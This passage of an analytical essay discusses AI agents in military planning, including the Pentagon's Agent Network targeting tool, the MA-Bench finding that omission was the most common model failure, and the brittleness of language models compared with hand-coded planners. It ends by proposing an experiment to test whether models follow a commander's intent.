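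Agent Network, a targeting tool that the Pentagon announced in June 2026, lies between these uses. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the tool does not select or strike targets autonomously. The agents still determine which developments a commander sees. Although commanders can reject bad options, they can't consider any that the software leaves out, and omission was the most common failure in MA-Bench. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing in the announcement but gives no results. An intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*) that it will be nearly impossible to govern all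 the agents that defence offices are creating.

Nichols thinks the Pentagon should go further and treat agents as subordinates, giving them a mission and a commander's intent. His evidence comes from dozens of agents that he runs in his basement as a hobby to look for underpriced computer hardware. He says they keep working within his intent when he is unreachable. He delegates more to them than the helicopter or drone experiments allowed. But a misunderstanding costs him the price of a graphics card, and he can keep rewriting his instructions until they work.

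### Encoding cost, brittleness and the missing trial

Learned models have greatly reduced the recurring work of encoding. Cycorp's two military experts needed about 45 hours to enter two courses of action, while current software accepts the documents as written. But some of the labour has moved to other tasks. In the third DASH experiment, people prepared the data for the winning tool. Huang and colleagues wrote rules to check their model's plans, and Wang and colleagues wrote rules to train theirs. MA-Bench needed an average of 126 expert-written requirements per scenario to measure how well the models had done. Testing now takes some of the expert time that building used to take, although an army can reuse a good test on every new model.

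The evidence on brittleness is more mixed. Language models can respond sensibly to a crisis that nobody encoded, which the Pilot's Associate could not. But their errors are harder to see. A hand-coded program with no rule for cloudy weather and a language model that overlooks the clouds may both recommend a missile that clouds make useless, but the language model can also justify its choice fluently. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* notes that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain scarce because of military secrecy, so armed forces may know more about these failures than outsiders do.

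In Shattuck's experiment, company commanders gave answers that their own commanders accepted 53% of the time. No public trial has repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the company commanders, and none has isolated the effect of the intent paragraph. Researchers could do both with one order in two versions that differ only in that paragraph. In one version the commander would sacrifice a bridge to save the reserve, and in the other the commander would do the opposite. Writing each version in five wordings and testing each wording with three setbacks would give 30 cases. For a given setback, the right answer should change with the version but not with the wording. In a second round, the researchers could delete the sentence about the bridge and count how often the model asked what the commander would prefer. Each commander would judge 15 answers in the first round, which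 would take two and a half hours at ten minutes each.
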